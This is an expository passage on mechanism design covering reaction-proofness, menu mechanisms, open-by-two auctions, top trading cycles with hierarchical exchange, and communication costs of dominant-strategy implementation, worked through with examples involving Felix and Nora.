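To use the theorem about illuminating steps, an organiser has to break the mechanism into steps and check that each piece of news is incentive-preserving. Wang and Zheng also give a single condition, *reaction-proofness*, that the organiser can check on the finished mechanism. They prove that a gradual mechanism for a strategy-proof rule is incentive compatible if and only if it is reaction-proof.

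### The condition

After Nora submits a report, the others' moves may decide which information set she reaches next. If she could reach either of two information sets next after the same report, we can call the pair a *fork*. In the open auction, Nora has a separate information set for each of Felix's bids, and any two of them form a fork. (She counts as present at the start, with a form that has only one option.)

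At a fork, Nora can report as if she were one type on one branch and another type on the other. Reaction-proofness requires that this never gives anyone else a reason to lie. To check it for Felix, we fix the strategies of everyone except him and Nora, so that only his reports can determine which branch she reaches. Telling the truth must then be at least as good for him as a lie that takes her to the other branch, even if she responds to the truth in the way that is worst for him and to the lie in the way that is best.

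In the general notation, i is the person who reacts and j is the person she reacts to. A gradual mechanism for f is reaction-proof if

f(θ¹) is at least as good for type θⱼ¹ as f(θ²)

for any two people i and j and any two lists of types θ¹ and θ² that meet three requirements:

1. Person i has two different information sets, hᵢ¹ and hᵢ², that can come next after the same report at the same earlier information set.
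2. The list θ¹ is still possible at some history in hᵢ¹, and θ² is still possible at some history in hᵢ².
3. The people other than i and j have some strategies s₋ᵢ,ⱼ that are consistent with both lists.

Here j's true type is θⱼ¹, and she considers pretending to be θⱼ². The types θᵢ¹ and θᵢ² are i's replies on the two branches.

The condition for an illuminating step involves the same comparison, but it applies to the two halves of a single information set, which offer the same options. Wang and Zheng note in the first version of their paper that the two information sets in a fork may offer different options.

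### News without a fork

A mechanism in which nobody ever faces a fork is reaction-proof. The three-step vote between L, M and R is an example if the administrator keeps Felix's report secret. Nora still learns that he has not reported {M} when she receives her second form. But she can't make her reply depend on this, because the vote would have ended if he had reported {M}. Only one information set can follow her report of {L, R}, so she faces no fork. Honesty would therefore be dominant in a mechanism with this structure for any strategy-proof rule, even though the participants learn about each other.

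### Why passing the test is enough

If the rule is strategy-proof and the mechanism is reaction-proof, Felix cannot gain by lying, whatever strategies the others use.

1. We can assume that Felix pretends to be a single type θⱼ² throughout, because any other lie gives the same result as a pretence of this kind. Play ends at z¹ if he is honest and at z² if he lies, and his true type θⱼ¹ strictly prefers the outcome at z².
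2. If some list θ₋ⱼ of the others' types were still possible at both z¹ and z², the two outcomes would be f(θⱼ¹, θ₋ⱼ) and f(θⱼ², θ₋ⱼ). Felix would then gain by misreporting his type in the direct mechanism, which strategy-proofness rules out. So no such list exists.
3. At least one other person, say Nora, must therefore have made a last report before z¹ that shares no type with her last report before z². If everyone's last reports overlapped, we could pick one shared type for each person and put together a list.
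4. Nora follows the same strategy in both cases. As long as she passes through the same information sets, she makes the same reports.
5. After the last information set that the two courses of play share, she must move again on both. If she had no further move on one of them, her last report there would contain all her later reports on the other, and the last reports would overlap.
6. She therefore reaches a fork. Everyone except Nora and Felix uses the same strategies on both courses, so reaction-proofness applies, and the outcome at z¹ is at least as good for Felix as the outcome at z². This contradicts step 1.

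Step 5 also explains why the second form in the secret vote is harmless. If Felix's report ends the vote, Nora's last report is {L, R}, which overlaps with anything she could have said on the second form.

### How to build the harmful reaction

If a mechanism fails the test, we can construct a plan for one person, i, that gives another person, j, a reason to lie. The mechanism fails when a fork for i, two lists θ¹ and θ², and strategies s₋ᵢ,ⱼ meet the three requirements, but type θⱼ¹ strictly prefers f(θ²) to f(θ¹). In the plan, i reports like type θᵢ² from hᵢ² onwards and like type θᵢ¹ everywhere else.

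If j is honest, i reports like θᵢ¹ throughout, and the outcome is f(θ¹). If j pretends to be θⱼ², i starts with the same reports as before, because both branches of a fork follow the same reports. She then reaches hᵢ² and switches to reporting like θᵢ², and the outcome is f(θ²), so j does better by lying.

Suppose we start from the lists "Felix 12, Nora 13" and "Felix 8, Nora 7" in the open auction. The construction then gives Nora the familiar plan to bid 7 if Felix bids 8, and to bid 13 otherwise.

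### Four voters and five candidates

Wang and Zheng illustrate the test with four voters and the candidates A, B, C, D and E. A voter of type A ranks the candidates in alphabetical order, and a voter of type E ranks them in reverse. The rule elects A if all four voters are of type A, B if three are, C if two are, D if one is and E if none is. It is strategy-proof because a voter who reports A rather than E always moves the result one place towards A.

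The voters report in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Voter 3 hears what voter 1 reported, and nobody hears anything else. The only fork is therefore at voter 3's turn, and only voter 1 determines which branch voter 3 reaches. The table shows who can win when voter 1 has type A.

| Reports of voters 2 and 4 | Winner if voter 1 is honest | Winner if voter 1 lies |
|---|---|---|
| both A | A or B | B or C |
| one A, one E | B or C | C or D |
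| both E | C or D | D or E |

Voter 3's reply decides between the two candidates in each cell. In every row, the worst result of honesty equals the best result of lying. Voter 1's lie moves the result one place in the wrong direction, and voter 3 can move it back by at most one place. The same reasoning applies if voter 1 is type E, so the mechanism is reaction-proof.

Now suppose that voter 4 also hears voter 1's report. Voter 2 reports A, while voters 3 and 4 both plan to report the opposite of voter 1. If voter 1 is of type A and says so, the four reports are A, A, E, E, and C wins. If she lies, the reports are E, A, A, A, and B wins. Her lie alone still moves the outcome one place away from A, but the reactions of voters 3 and 4 now move it two places toward A, so truth-telling is no longer dominant.

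The test detects this at voter 3's fork because it fixes voter 4's strategy rather than her report. If her strategy is to oppose voter 1, her report changes when voter 1 lies, and both lists of reports are consistent with that strategy. Voter 4's fork doesn't need a separate check. Wang and Zheng note that, when the others' strategies are fixed, it is enough to check the people who are among the first to learn about a choice.

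### A stronger condition

To check reaction-proofness in this example, we had to work out which candidates could win for each of the possible reports of voters 2 and 4. This becomes laborious with more voters and more forks, so Wang and Zheng also define *strong reaction-proofness*, which is easier to check.

Strong reaction-proofness applies to any fork for person i and any two histories, h¹ on one branch and h² on the other, that are consistent with the same strategies of everyone except i and j. It requires that after at least one of the two histories, j is indifferent among all outcomes still possible. This must hold for every type j might have, including types her earlier actions have ruled out, because a person who has lied still judges the outcome by her true preferences.

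It is often easy to see that this condition holds, because everything that matters to j is already settled after one of the two histories. This is true of several safe announcements described earlier, such as telling Felix whether Nora has reported {M} in the vote between L, M and R, or telling Nora whether Felix has made a losing bid of 5.

We can see why the condition is sufficient by holding the others' strategies fixed and comparing the course of play in which j is honest with the one in which she lies. Each course has an earliest point from which every type of j would be indifferent among all outcomes still possible. No other person can have reached one branch of a fork before that point on the honest course and the other branch before that point on the lying course. If someone had, strong reaction-proofness would make j indifferent at that fork on one of the two courses, so the point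 on that course would not be the earliest.

It follows, as in step 5 of the proof above, that everyone else's latest reports at the two points overlap, so some list θ₋ⱼ of the others' types is possible at both. If j's true type is θⱼ¹, she finds the honest outcome as good as f(θⱼ¹, θ₋ⱼ) and the outcome of pretending to be θⱼ² as good as f(θⱼ², θ₋ⱼ). Since the rule is strategy-proof, she does not gain by lying.

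The condition is not necessary for honesty to be dominant, and the vote among four is a counterexample. In the original version, where only voter 3 hears anything, suppose voter 2 reports A. If voter 1 also reports A, the winner can still be A, B or C, and if voter 1 reports E, it can still be B, C or D. Voter 1 is not indifferent among the possible winners in either case, so the mechanism is not strongly reaction-proof, although honesty is dominant. The vote among L, M and R also fails the stronger condition if Felix learns exactly what Nora reported. After {L} the winner can be L or M, and after {R} it can be M or R.

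### Choosing from menus

The idea behind the stronger condition comes from *Menu mechanisms* (Mackenzie and Zhou, 2022). In a menu mechanism, each person repeatedly chooses from a menu of things she might be assigned, such as paintings, schools or jobs, instead of reporting sets of types. The honest choice is her favourite item on the menu. *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020) covers a narrower class in which each person gets the item she chose last, which menu mechanisms in general don't guarantee.

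A standard example is *deferred acceptance*, a procedure for assigning students to schools. Each student applies to a school. The schools provisionally keep the applicants they rank highest, up to their capacity, and reject the rest. A rejected student then applies to any school that has not rejected her, which may displace another student. The procedure ends when no rejected student has a school left to try.

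Suppose Nora can tell apart two things that Felix might have done, with everyone else's strategies fixed. Mackenzie and Zhou call a menu mechanism reaction-proof if, in every such situation, Felix's assignment is already final in at least one of the two cases.

Deferred acceptance meets this condition if students see only their own menus. If Nora applies to school a and is rejected, her next menu contains all the other schools, regardless of who took her place. She cannot respond differently to different rivals, so her responses give Felix no reason to misreport his preferences.

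Hiding people's choices from each other is not always enough to keep truth-telling dominant. Mackenzie and Zhou give an example with two people and three objects in which neither sees what the other chooses. The person with priority can still infer the other person's choice from the menu she receives. If she then takes whatever he asked for, he does better by asking for something he likes less.

### Honesty after a mistake

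Suppose Nora prefers school a to b and b to c, but she clicks on b by mistake, and b rejects her. Her next menu contains a and c, and the honest choice is a. But if we translate the menus into sets of types, her click on b has left only the rankings bac and bca. Choosing a means reporting {bac}, and choosing c means reporting {bca}. Her true ranking, abc, is in neither set, so truth-telling in a gradual mechanism no longer determines her choice.

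Mackenzie and Zhou want honesty to remain best in such cases too. A strategy is *everywhere dominant* if, from every history onwards, it is at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the other participants do next. This includes histories that a participant reaches only by departing from the strategy herself. If she cannot tell several histories apart, her choice must be best at each of them.

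The secret version of the vote between L, M and R shows that this is more demanding than dominance. For a voter of type M, reporting {M} at the start is dominant. Suppose Nora has this type but reports {L, R} by mistake, and then gets the second form. If Felix reported {L}, she has to report {R} to elect M, and if he reported {R}, she has to report {L}. She doesn't know which he reported, and neither answer is best in both cases, so no strategy is everywhere dominant for her. If the administrator told her Felix's report, she could still elect M by reporting the opposite.

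In menu mechanisms, hiding information cannot undermine honesty in this way. A person needs only the menu to choose her favourite item, so she can still do so however little she knows about the others. Mackenzie and Zhou show that hiding information in these mechanisms preserves everywhere dominance, because the others have fewer ways to react. Obvious dominance, which compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of a deviation, is easier to achieve when information is revealed. In one of their examples, honest choices are everywhere dominant but not obviously dominant if one person does not learn what another has done, and obviously dominant but not everywhere dominant if she does.

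### When choosing the favourite is everywhere dominant

Mackenzie and Zhou prove that honest choices are everywhere dominant in a menu mechanism that carries out a strategy-proof rule, provided that it is reaction-proof in their sense and meets two further conditions. Each person's menus must be *non-repeating*, meaning either that she can never choose something she has chosen before, or that she can never choose something she has previously passed over. The set of possible preferences must also be *rich*, meaning that each person might have any strict ranking of her own possible assignments. (She must also break any ties consistently.)

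They begin with the case in which everyone sees everything, and show that honesty is best at every history as long as the others are honest from then on. They then extend the result to strange behaviour by the others. Suppose Felix could gain by deviating from honesty at some point, given what the others plan to do. The proof replaces each of the others, one at a time, with an honest person:

- If Nora cannot tell whether Felix has deviated, there is a ranking that would lead her to make the same choices honestly. Non-repeating menus ensure that her choices do not contradict each other, and richness ensures that the ranking is one she might have.
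- If she can tell, Felix's assignment is already final in one of the two cases, so we need only a ranking that explains her choices in the other.

Either way, Felix still gains by deviating after the replacement. Once everyone else is honest, his gain contradicts the result for the case in which everyone sees everything.

A second theorem deals with unwanted dominant strategies, like the one that prevented the swap in Mizukami and Wakayama's example with two traders. Suppose that nobody is ever indifferent between two assignments of her own, and that no group can misreport together to benefit one member without hurting any other. Under these assumptions and the other conditions above, people may have several everywhere-dominant strategies, but every combination of them leads to the outcome the rule prescribes.

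### What each framework covers

If nobody is indifferent between assignments, non-repeating menu mechanisms are a special case of gradual mechanisms. The two papers still differ in their assumptions and guarantees.

| | Wang and Zheng | Mackenzie and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| People choose | a set of their own types | an assignment from a menu |
| People may care about | the whole outcome | only their own assignment |
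| Possible preferences | any set of rankings, with or without ties | must include every strict ranking of a person's own assignments |
| Guarantee | dominance from the start | dominance from every history |
| Reaction-proofness is | necessary and sufficient, if the rule is strategy-proof | part of a sufficient condition |

Wang and Zheng's stronger condition also requires only indifference, whereas Mackenzie and Zhou require the assignment itself to be final. If Felix is certain to get one of two identical prints, but Nora can still affect which one, he meets the indifference requirement but not the finality requirement.

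The vote with four voters and five candidates does not satisfy richness, because the voters have only two of the 120 strict rankings. Adding the other rankings would not help, because everyone in an election is assigned the same candidate, and by Gibbard's theorem only dictatorial rules would then be strategy-proof if more than two candidates could win. Mackenzie and Zhou therefore apply their results to elections with two candidates.

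Auctions are not rich either, because no bidder would rather win at a higher price than at a lower one. Mackenzie and Zhou therefore add types with such preferences, apply their theorem to the enlarged set, and then prune the choices that only the added types would make. This method covers rising-price auctions in which each bidder wants at most one item, provided that no bidder is ever exactly indifferent between winning and losing. That condition holds, for example, when prices are whole numbers and values are not.

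## How much can participants be told in auctions and in the exchange of objects?

If both values and prices are whole numbers, several bidders may want to leave a rising-price auction at the same price, so the auctioneer needs a rule for ties. Wang and Zheng study the case where ties are broken by a random draw. They find that the auctioneer can safely reveal everything that happened at earlier prices, but only part of what is happening at the current price.

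### A rising price with ties

Each bidder's value is a whole number from 1 to some maximum m, and the price starts at 1. At every price below m, each remaining bidder either stays or leaves:

- If two or more bidders stay, the price goes up by 1.
- If exactly one bidder stays, she wins and pays the current price.
- If all of them leave, the auctioneer draws a winner from those who have just left, and the winner pays the current price.
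- If the price reaches m, the auctioneer draws a winner from the remaining bidders, and the winner pays m.

An honest bidder stays while the price is below her value and leaves when the price reaches it. Each choice narrows the set of values she might have, as a gradual mechanism requires.

The auction also ends only when the second-price rule has settled the outcome. If Nora alone stays at 6, at least one rival left at 6, so the second-highest reported value is 6 and she pays 6. If everyone leaves at 6, at least two bidders share the highest value. The auction is therefore a gradual mechanism, whatever the bidders learn about each other. It also protects Nora's privacy better than a sealed bid would, because the auctioneer never learns how far above 6 she would have gone.

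It is harder to decide how much bidders should learn. Wang and Zheng point out that open bidding can make people suspect a rival of staying in only to push up the price. But hiding bids may be impractical in an auction house and may lead people to doubt the auctioneer's integrity.

### One bidder watches another

With two bidders and prices of 1 and 2, truth-telling is no longer a dominant strategy for Felix if Nora can see his choice and copy it. The table shows his expected gain when the painting is worth 2 to him and he chooses first.

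| Nora's choice at a price of 1 | Felix stays (honest) | Felix leaves |
|---|---|---|
| leaves | 1 | 0.5 |
| stays | 0 | 0 |

In each row, Felix does at least as well by staying as by leaving. But if Nora copies him, he gets 0 by staying and 0.5 by leaving.

Nora can lose by copying Felix. If the painting is worth 1 to her and she stays because he did, she has an even chance of paying 2 for it. If it is worth 2 to her and she leaves because he did, she gives up a certain gain of 1 for an even chance of winning the painting. A dominant strategy must still be the best response to such plans.

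The temptation can be much larger when there are more prices. Suppose the painting is worth 10 to Felix and Nora copies him at every price. If he is honest, they tie at 10 and he gains nothing, but if he leaves at 1, they tie there and his expected gain is 4.5.

The coin toss is essential here. Chew and Wang (2022), in *Generalizing Obvious Dominance using the Sure-thing Principle*, note that in Li's auction experiment nobody won after a tie. Under that rule, a bidder who leaves gets nothing, whatever the others do. Honesty is then obviously dominant, so open bidding would be harmless, but the painting goes unsold whenever there is a tie for the highest value. With a coin toss, a bidder who leaves early might win the painting cheaply, while one who stays might win nothing, so honesty is not obviously dominant even if bidders choose in secret.

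Chew and Wang suggest that a bidder can still see why she should stay by considering two cases separately. If everyone else leaves at the current price, she is certain to win by staying but needs luck to win by leaving. If somebody else stays, she loses by leaving and can do no worse by following her honest plan. This reasoning applies the *sure-thing principle*, under which a person should choose an action if she would choose it whether or not some event happens. But Felix cannot reason this way when Nora copies him, because his own choice determines which case he is in.

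### A third bidder hears whether two have stayed

Suppose there are three bidders, and the prices are still 1 and 2. Felix and Ines choose at the same time. The auctioneer tells Nora whether both stayed, and then she chooses. Wang and Zheng show that truth-telling remains a dominant strategy.

If Ines leaves, Nora hears "no" whatever Felix does, so she cannot react to his choice. We therefore need to check Felix's incentives only when Ines stays.

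| Felix's value | Nora's choice if he is honest | Nora's choice if he lies | Gain from honesty | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | leaves | stays | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | stays | leaves | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | stays | leaves | 0 | −1/2 |
| 1 | leaves | stays | 0 | −1/3 |

Once Ines has stayed, Felix cannot win at a price of 1, because he loses if he leaves and the price rises to 2 if he stays. He therefore gains nothing by leaving early when his value is 2. If his value is 1 and he stays, he may have to pay more than the painting is worth to him. The chance of this is 1/2 if Nora leaves and 1/3 if she stays, which explains the last two rows.

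The same reasoning applies to Ines, and nobody moves after Nora. All four comparisons favour honesty, so the announcement is incentive-preserving.

The auctioneer could not safely tell Nora how many of the two had stayed. If Ines left, Nora would know what Felix had done and could copy him. If Felix had a value of 2, he would gain nothing by staying, but leaving would give him a one-in-three chance of winning at a price of 1.

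### The open-by-two auction

Wang and Zheng's *open-by-two* auction extends this idea to any number of bidders and prices. At each price, the remaining bidders choose in a fixed order whether to stay. Everyone knows all the choices made at earlier prices. Once two bidders have stayed at the current price, those still to choose also see every choice made so far at that price. Until then, they learn only that at most one bidder has stayed at that price.

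Telling bidders what happened at earlier prices is harmless because the auction continues only if at least two bidders stay. Anyone who left at an earlier price has therefore lost, and nobody's reaction can change that.

The auctioneer must be more careful when telling bidders about others' choices at the current price. Suppose the price is 6, and the bidders choose in the order Felix, Ines, Nora, Omar. Felix leaves, and then Ines and Nora stay. Before choosing, Ines and Nora are each told only that at most one bidder has stayed, but Omar sees all three earlier choices.

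Omar's reaction cannot give Ines a reason to leave early. If she had left, Nora would have heard the same message and, following the same plan, would still have stayed, so Ines would have lost whatever Omar did. Nora would also have lost by leaving, because Ines had already stayed when Nora chose. Felix could not have gained by staying if his value is 6, because Ines would still have stayed and he could have won only at a price of at least 7.

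The general proof follows the same pattern. A later bidder can learn whether Felix stayed or left at the current price only if someone other than Felix has already stayed. That person chose either before Felix or while she still knew only that at most one bidder had stayed. If we hold her plan fixed, she stays whatever Felix does, so if he leaves, he has lost, and his result is settled on one of the two courses of play. The auction is therefore strongly reaction-proof, and honesty is dominant.

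The auctioneer has to keep little secret, and only briefly. The first bidder to stay at a given price remains hidden only until a second bidder stays or the price changes. The second decision to stay also makes it certain that the price will rise.

### Why the auctioneer can say no more

Wang and Zheng call an incentive compatible gradual mechanism *transparent* if only one person moves at a time and telling participants anything more would mean that truth-telling is no longer a dominant strategy. They prove that the open-by-two auction is transparent.

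Suppose the price is 6 and Omar has heard that at most one of the three bidders before him has stayed. There are four possibilities: nobody has stayed, or only Felix, only Ines or only Nora has. Any further news would split these possibilities into two groups, one that includes "nobody" and another that includes at least one case in which a single bidder has stayed.

For example, the auctioneer might tell Omar whether Ines has stayed. Suppose the painting is worth 7 to Ines and 6 to Felix and Nora, who are both honest. Omar plans to leave at 6 unless he hears that Ines has stayed, in which case he will leave at 7. If Ines is honest, she and Omar tie at 7, and she gains nothing. If she leaves at 6, so does everyone else, and she has a one in four chance of winning the painting for 1 less than it is worth to her.

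We can construct the same kind of plan for any way of sorting the possibilities into two groups. We take the group without "nobody stayed" and choose someone in it who may have stayed alone. Omar stays if he hears that the outcome is in that group and leaves if he hears that it is in the other. The person we chose can then make everyone leave by choosing to leave. Even telling Omar only that "somebody has stayed" would have this effect.

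This result is about adding news to the open-by-two auction and does not rule out auctions that release different news instead. Wang and Zheng also hypothesize, more broadly, that honesty is dominant in a rising-price auction if and only if nobody can find out whether a particular rival has stayed at the current price while it is still possible that everyone else will leave.

### Trading paintings in circles

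Suppose Nora owns painting a, Felix owns b and Ines owns c, and they want to trade without money. The classic procedure is *top trading cycles*, which David Gale devised and Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974. Each person points to the owner of their favourite painting, possibly themselves. There is always at least one circle of people who point to each other in turn. Everyone in a circle takes their favourite painting and leaves, and the others repeat the process with the remaining paintings.

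From best to worst, their preferences are:

- Nora: b, c, a
- Felix: c, a, b
- Ines: b, a, c

Nora points to Felix, but Felix and Ines point to each other, so Felix and Ines swap objects. Nora keeps object a, her last choice. If she had pointed to Ines instead, Felix and Ines would still have swapped.

The rule is strategy-proof. If a circle forms without a participant, she cannot prevent it by pointing elsewhere. She also loses nothing by first asking for something she may not get, because anyone whose chain of pointing leads to her has to wait until she trades.

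But honesty may stop being dominant if people take turns pointing and can see each other's choices. The table shows which painting Nora gets if Felix always points to Ines.

| Ines points to | Nora points to Felix (honest) | Nora points to Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Felix | a | a |
| Nora | b | c |

In each row, honesty gives Nora a painting she likes at least as much as the one she would get by lying. But if Ines sees where Nora points, Ines can point to Felix when Nora is honest and to Nora when Nora lies. Nora then gets painting a if she is honest and painting c, which she prefers, if she lies.

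Honesty is not obviously dominant here even if Ines sees nothing, because the worst result of pointing honestly, a, is worse for her than the best result of the lie, c. Chew and Wang cite several papers finding that top trading cycles may have no obviously dominant implementation with three or more participants. An organiser who wants people to report in stages may therefore have to settle for ordinary dominance and control what participants see.

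### Inherited ownership

*Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange* (Pápai, 2000) extended top trading cycles to objects that nobody owns in advance. Under a *hierarchical exchange rule*, the organiser gives each object a first owner and decides in advance who will inherit it if that owner leaves with something else. Who inherits an object can depend on what the people who have already left took. A person may own several objects at once or none, but she can leave with only one.

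At every stage, each remaining object belongs to exactly one remaining person. A person keeps every object she owns until she leaves, so she has no reason to rush into a trade.

Top trading cycles is the hierarchical exchange rule in which everyone starts with one object. A serial dictatorship is another, in which the first person owns everything, takes her favourite object and leaves the rest to the second person, who does the same.

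Pápai proved that hierarchical exchange rules are the only ones that meet three conditions. First, no other allocation makes somebody better off without making anyone worse off. Second, no group can misreport in a way that benefits one member and harms none. Third, the rule is *reallocation-proof*. According to *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), this last condition rules out deals in which two people both misreport, receive different objects as a result, and then swap them, leaving at least one of them better off and neither worse off than if they had been honest.

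### Renounce, designate, assert

Wang and Zheng show how to carry out any hierarchical exchange rule in stages while keeping truth-telling a dominant strategy. They adapt a procedure that Chew and Wang designed for top trading cycles. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Wang and Zheng analysed the procedure only for that case. In the 2026 version, they assume that nobody is indifferent between two objects, everyone prefers any object to none, and people care only about what they themselves receive.

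The administrator keeps a *tentative menu* for each person. If she has been honest, it contains her favourite among the remaining objects. At first, it contains everything. Each stage then has up to three parts:

1. **Renunciation.** The administrator goes through the owners who have no trading partner, in a fixed order. Each says whether her favourite is among her own objects. If one of them says yes, the administrator stops asking, and she goes to part 3 by herself.
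2. **Designation.** If none of them claims her own objects, the administrator goes through the same owners again. Each names the owner of her favourite as her trading partner. As soon as a circle of partners forms, its members go to part 3.
3. **Assertion.** Each person in the circle picks an object from her tentative menu and leaves with it. If there are several people, they pick at the same time. The others inherit any objects that those who left owned but nobody took, and the next stage begins.

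Each answer narrows the person's tentative menu. If she says that her favourite is not among her own objects, the administrator removes her objects from the menu. Once she has named a partner, only that partner's objects remain on the menu. The administrator skips any question that has only one possible answer.

A person who renounces her objects still owns them. She is only saying that she prefers another object. If someone else gets that object, she can still keep one of her own later.

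Suppose Nora owns paintings a and b, Felix owns c and d, and Ines will inherit the paintings they don't take. Nora likes c best, and Felix likes a best. Both tell the administrator that they don't own their favourite. Each has only one possible partner, so the administrator skips the designation questions. Nora then picks c from the menu {c, d}, Felix picks a from the menu {a, b}, and Ines inherits b and d and takes the one she prefers. The administrator never learns how Nora ranks a, b and d.

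In a gradual mechanism, nobody may contradict her earlier answers, and an honest person must always have an honest option, so the administrator has to update the tentative menus in a way that meets both requirements. A person keeps her partner and her menu from one stage to the next unless the partner leaves. If somebody else takes an object on her menu, the administrator resets the menu to all the remaining objects, since her favourite may be gone. If nobody has taken anything on her menu, her favourite must still be available, so the menu stays the same even if her partner has left and someone else has inherited the objects.

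The procedure completes one circle at a time, whereas top trading cycles can complete several in the same round. The result is the same if everyone is honest. An object can leave only in a circle that includes its owner, so the members of a circle can wait for each other without losing the objects they want.

### Why honesty stays dominant in the exchange

Participants see only the options on their own forms, so they don't see whom the others have named as partners. Wang and Zheng use this to show that the only way a person can affect what others learn is by leaving.

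To see why, suppose Felix changes one of his answers while everyone else keeps the same plan. If he claims one of his own objects instead of renouncing them, he leaves immediately. If he picks a different object during assertion, he leaves either way.

Suppose instead that Felix names a different partner. Nobody sees this, so the others get the same questions as before and give the same answers. If neither choice puts him in a circle at that stage, the same circle forms either way, and the same people leave with the same objects. The next stage then starts the same way for everyone except Felix. The same argument applies at each stage until one of his choices puts him in a circle and he leaves.

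One case needs a separate argument. Felix's choice of partner may complete a circle that includes Nora, who then has to pick an object before he has left. If he had named someone else, she would still be waiting. There are two ways her wait could end:

- She may end up in a circle later. Her tentative menu will not have changed, so she will face exactly the same question and will not know that Felix chose differently.
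- Her partner may leave without her. The chain of partners that starts with her partner leads to Felix, so he must have left in the same circle.

So whenever Nora can respond differently to two choices by Felix, in at least one of the two cases he has already left with his object and does not care who gets the others. The procedure is therefore strongly reaction-proof. Because hierarchical exchange rules are also strategy-proof, truth-telling is a dominant strategy.

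In the example with three owners, Ines would no longer know whether Nora had named her or Felix. She would have to make the same choice in both cases, so Nora would only have to compare results within a row of the table. The argument would fail if Felix cared which painting Nora received, because her choice could then reward or punish him for his report even after he had left with his own painting.

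## What does dominance cost, and what guarantees are weaker?

An organiser can make truth-telling dominant for any strategy-proof rule by using the direct mechanism. But people may then have to report far more than he needs to know. If he asks for less by proceeding in stages, he has to limit what they see along the way. Both drawbacks can be serious, so economists and computer scientists have also looked for weaker guarantees.

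### Short questions and long reports

Suppose 30 paintings are for sale, and how much Nora values each one depends on which others she gets. To report her full type, she has to give a value for every set of paintings, and there are more than a billion sets.

Asking for bids in stages can greatly shorten the exchange. Suppose Nora and Felix bid for a million identical bonds, and each further bond is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The organiser wants the bonds to go where they are worth most, so he asks Nora what her 500,000th bond would be worth to her and Felix what his 500,001st would be worth to him. If Nora names the higher number, she should get at least 500,000 bonds, and otherwise she should get fewer. Each comparison halves the range of possible splits, so about 20 are enough.

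Calculating the payments requires only a few more numbers. Nora pays the amount Felix loses because she takes part, which is his value for all the bonds minus his value for the ones he gets. Felix reports these two values, and Nora reports her own two so that his payment can be calculated the same way.

Honesty is an ex post equilibrium of this mechanism but not a dominant strategy. Felix hears Nora's answers before he states the values that determine her payment, so he could plan to make her pay more if she answers honestly than if she lies.

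Dobzinski and colleagues show that no redesign removes the problem, assuming that everyone sees all messages and that a bidder who gets nothing pays nothing. They measure communication in bits (yes-or-no answers). With two bidders and m identical units, the number of bits required grows only like a power of log m for an ex post equilibrium, but at least in proportion to m log m for dominant strategies.

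They find a similar gap for m different items if bidders have *gross-substitutes* valuations, meaning that raising the price of one item never makes a bidder give up another whose price has not changed. The number of bits then grows polynomially in m for an ex post equilibrium but exponentially for dominant strategies.

### Two rooms of paintings

Rubinstein and colleagues gave the first proof of an exponential gap. Their proof builds on the earlier example of Felix and Nora. Honesty is dominant there because Felix names only a way to split some paintings into halves, and Nora then takes the half she wants. The two halves of his true split are again worth 4 and 1 to him, and any other half is worth nothing.

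Now suppose there are two rooms, each with its own set of paintings, and Felix's total value is the sum of his values for the two rooms. If he reports both splits, Nora can respond as follows.

| Felix's report | What Nora leaves him | Felix's value |
|---|---|---|
| both splits true | the half he likes less in each room | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| true in room 1, false in room 2 | his favourite half in room 1 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

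Felix does better by lying about room 2. Settling room 1 before asking about room 2 doesn't help, because Nora can then use room 2 to reward him for lying about room 1.

With 20 paintings in each room, there are 92,378 ways to split a room in half. Felix can name a split with 17 bits and Nora can reply with one, so the two rooms take 36 bits. In a direct mechanism, Nora must say which half she wants for every split in both rooms, which takes 184,756 bits. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that, without payments, the communication needed for dominant strategies grows as fast as this full report, up to a constant factor.

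The proof supposes that a much shorter mechanism exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Take a pair of splits, one for each room. Call it *open* if the organiser has not yet ruled out any of the four combinations of halves that Nora might want.
2. Suppose Felix's true pair is open. If he had to give a different answer for another pair that shares one of its splits, Nora could react as in the table. Both pairs must therefore lead to the same answer.
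3. Any two open pairs (A, B) and (A′, B′) must also lead to the same answer, because each shares a split with (A, B′).
4. If Nora sends few bits, most pairs stay open for most of her possible types, so some are still open when the exchange ends.
5. Felix has given the same answers for all of these pairs. The organiser therefore can't tell which one is his, but he needs to know this to apply the rule.

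Hiding Felix's answers from Nora saves at most about half the communication in this example. Payments don't help much either. Rubinstein and colleagues add types of Felix who value nothing in a room and care only about money. If Felix's payment could still vary after he starts answering, Nora could use it to reward such a type for lying.

A gap of this kind is at most exponential. If a staged mechanism takes c bits, there are fewer than 2ᶜ points at which someone might have to answer. Everyone could submit their answers for all these points in advance, at the same time. Nobody could then react to anybody else, so honesty would be dominant.

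### Where dominance is cheaper

With two bidders, the communication gap can be much smaller if the organiser allows for a wide enough range of valuations. Dobzinski proves in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* that any mechanism with a truthful ex post equilibrium can then be replaced by one with dominant strategies, with only a polynomial increase in communication.

The reason is that each bidder faces a menu of prices that depends only on the other's valuation. When the range of valuations is wide, a mechanism with little communication can generate only a limited number of menus, so it takes few bits to identify one. Nora and Felix can therefore tell each other at the same time which menu the other will face. Neither can affect their own menu, and each chooses the most profitable set from it. (The full construction also has to deal with ties.)

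Gross-substitutes valuations are an exception because the range of possible valuations is too narrow. In the generalised Vickrey auction, the price Felix pays for a set is the value Nora loses by giving it up, so his menu reveals her entire valuation, which takes exponentially many bits to identify. A staged mechanism can find Felix's best set without working out the rest of the menu. If more valuations were possible, this shortcut would give some types a reason to lie.

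The result does not extend to three bidders. Dobzinski and colleagues give an example with unrestricted valuations in which dominance again requires exponentially more communication than an ex post equilibrium. They also find that in dominant-strategy mechanisms for such valuations, a bidder's first message settles what she gets and pays, unless she sends a special message that postpones the decision. This structure resembles strong reaction-proofness, under which others may learn which of two choices a person made only if one of those choices already settles her result.

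An organiser may be able to reduce communication by accepting a slightly worse allocation. For m identical units with decreasing marginal values, Dobzinski and colleagues describe a dominant-strategy mechanism that comes as close as desired to the maximum total value, and the number of questions it asks grows like a power of log m. For m different items and unrestricted valuations, however, no deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism with a manageable amount of communication can guarantee much more than 1/m of the maximum. Randomising allows the organiser to guarantee about 1/√m of it.

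### The price of secrecy

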